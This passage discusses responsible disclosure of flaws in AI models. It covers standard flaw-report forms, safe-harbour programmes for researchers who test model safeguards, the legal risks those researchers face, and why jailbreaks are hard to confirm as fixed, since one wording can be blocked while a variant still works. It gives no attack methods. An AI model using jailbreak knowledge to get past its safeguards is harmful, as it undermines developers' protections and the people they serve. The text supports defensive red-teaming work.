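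Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed broader changes in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, which would make them easier to reproduce and prioritise. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover more than security and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. This matters especially for jailbreaks, because one that works on one company's model may also work on a competitor's.

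The safe harbour affects what becomes public because researchers who test a model's safeguards may be breaking its terms of use, and could lose their accounts or be sued after reporting the results. Some will keep quiet, and others may post their methods anonymously, where attackers can read them as soon as the developer does. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on laws for security research, told the workshop that existing legal protections should extend to testing for bias, discrimination and other harmful outputs. A promise from the developer is quicker to obtain than a new law, but the developer sets its terms and can withdraw it.

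Even with these protections, a deadline designed for software flaws would suit AI models poorly. A software maintainer can usually repair the faulty code and test whether the attack still works, but an AI developer may block one wording of a jailbreak and miss a slightly different one. Because models give varying answers, a few failed attempts do not prove that the flaw is gone. Before publishing the method, a researcher would need to try many variations many times, and preferably ask other affected developers to do the same.
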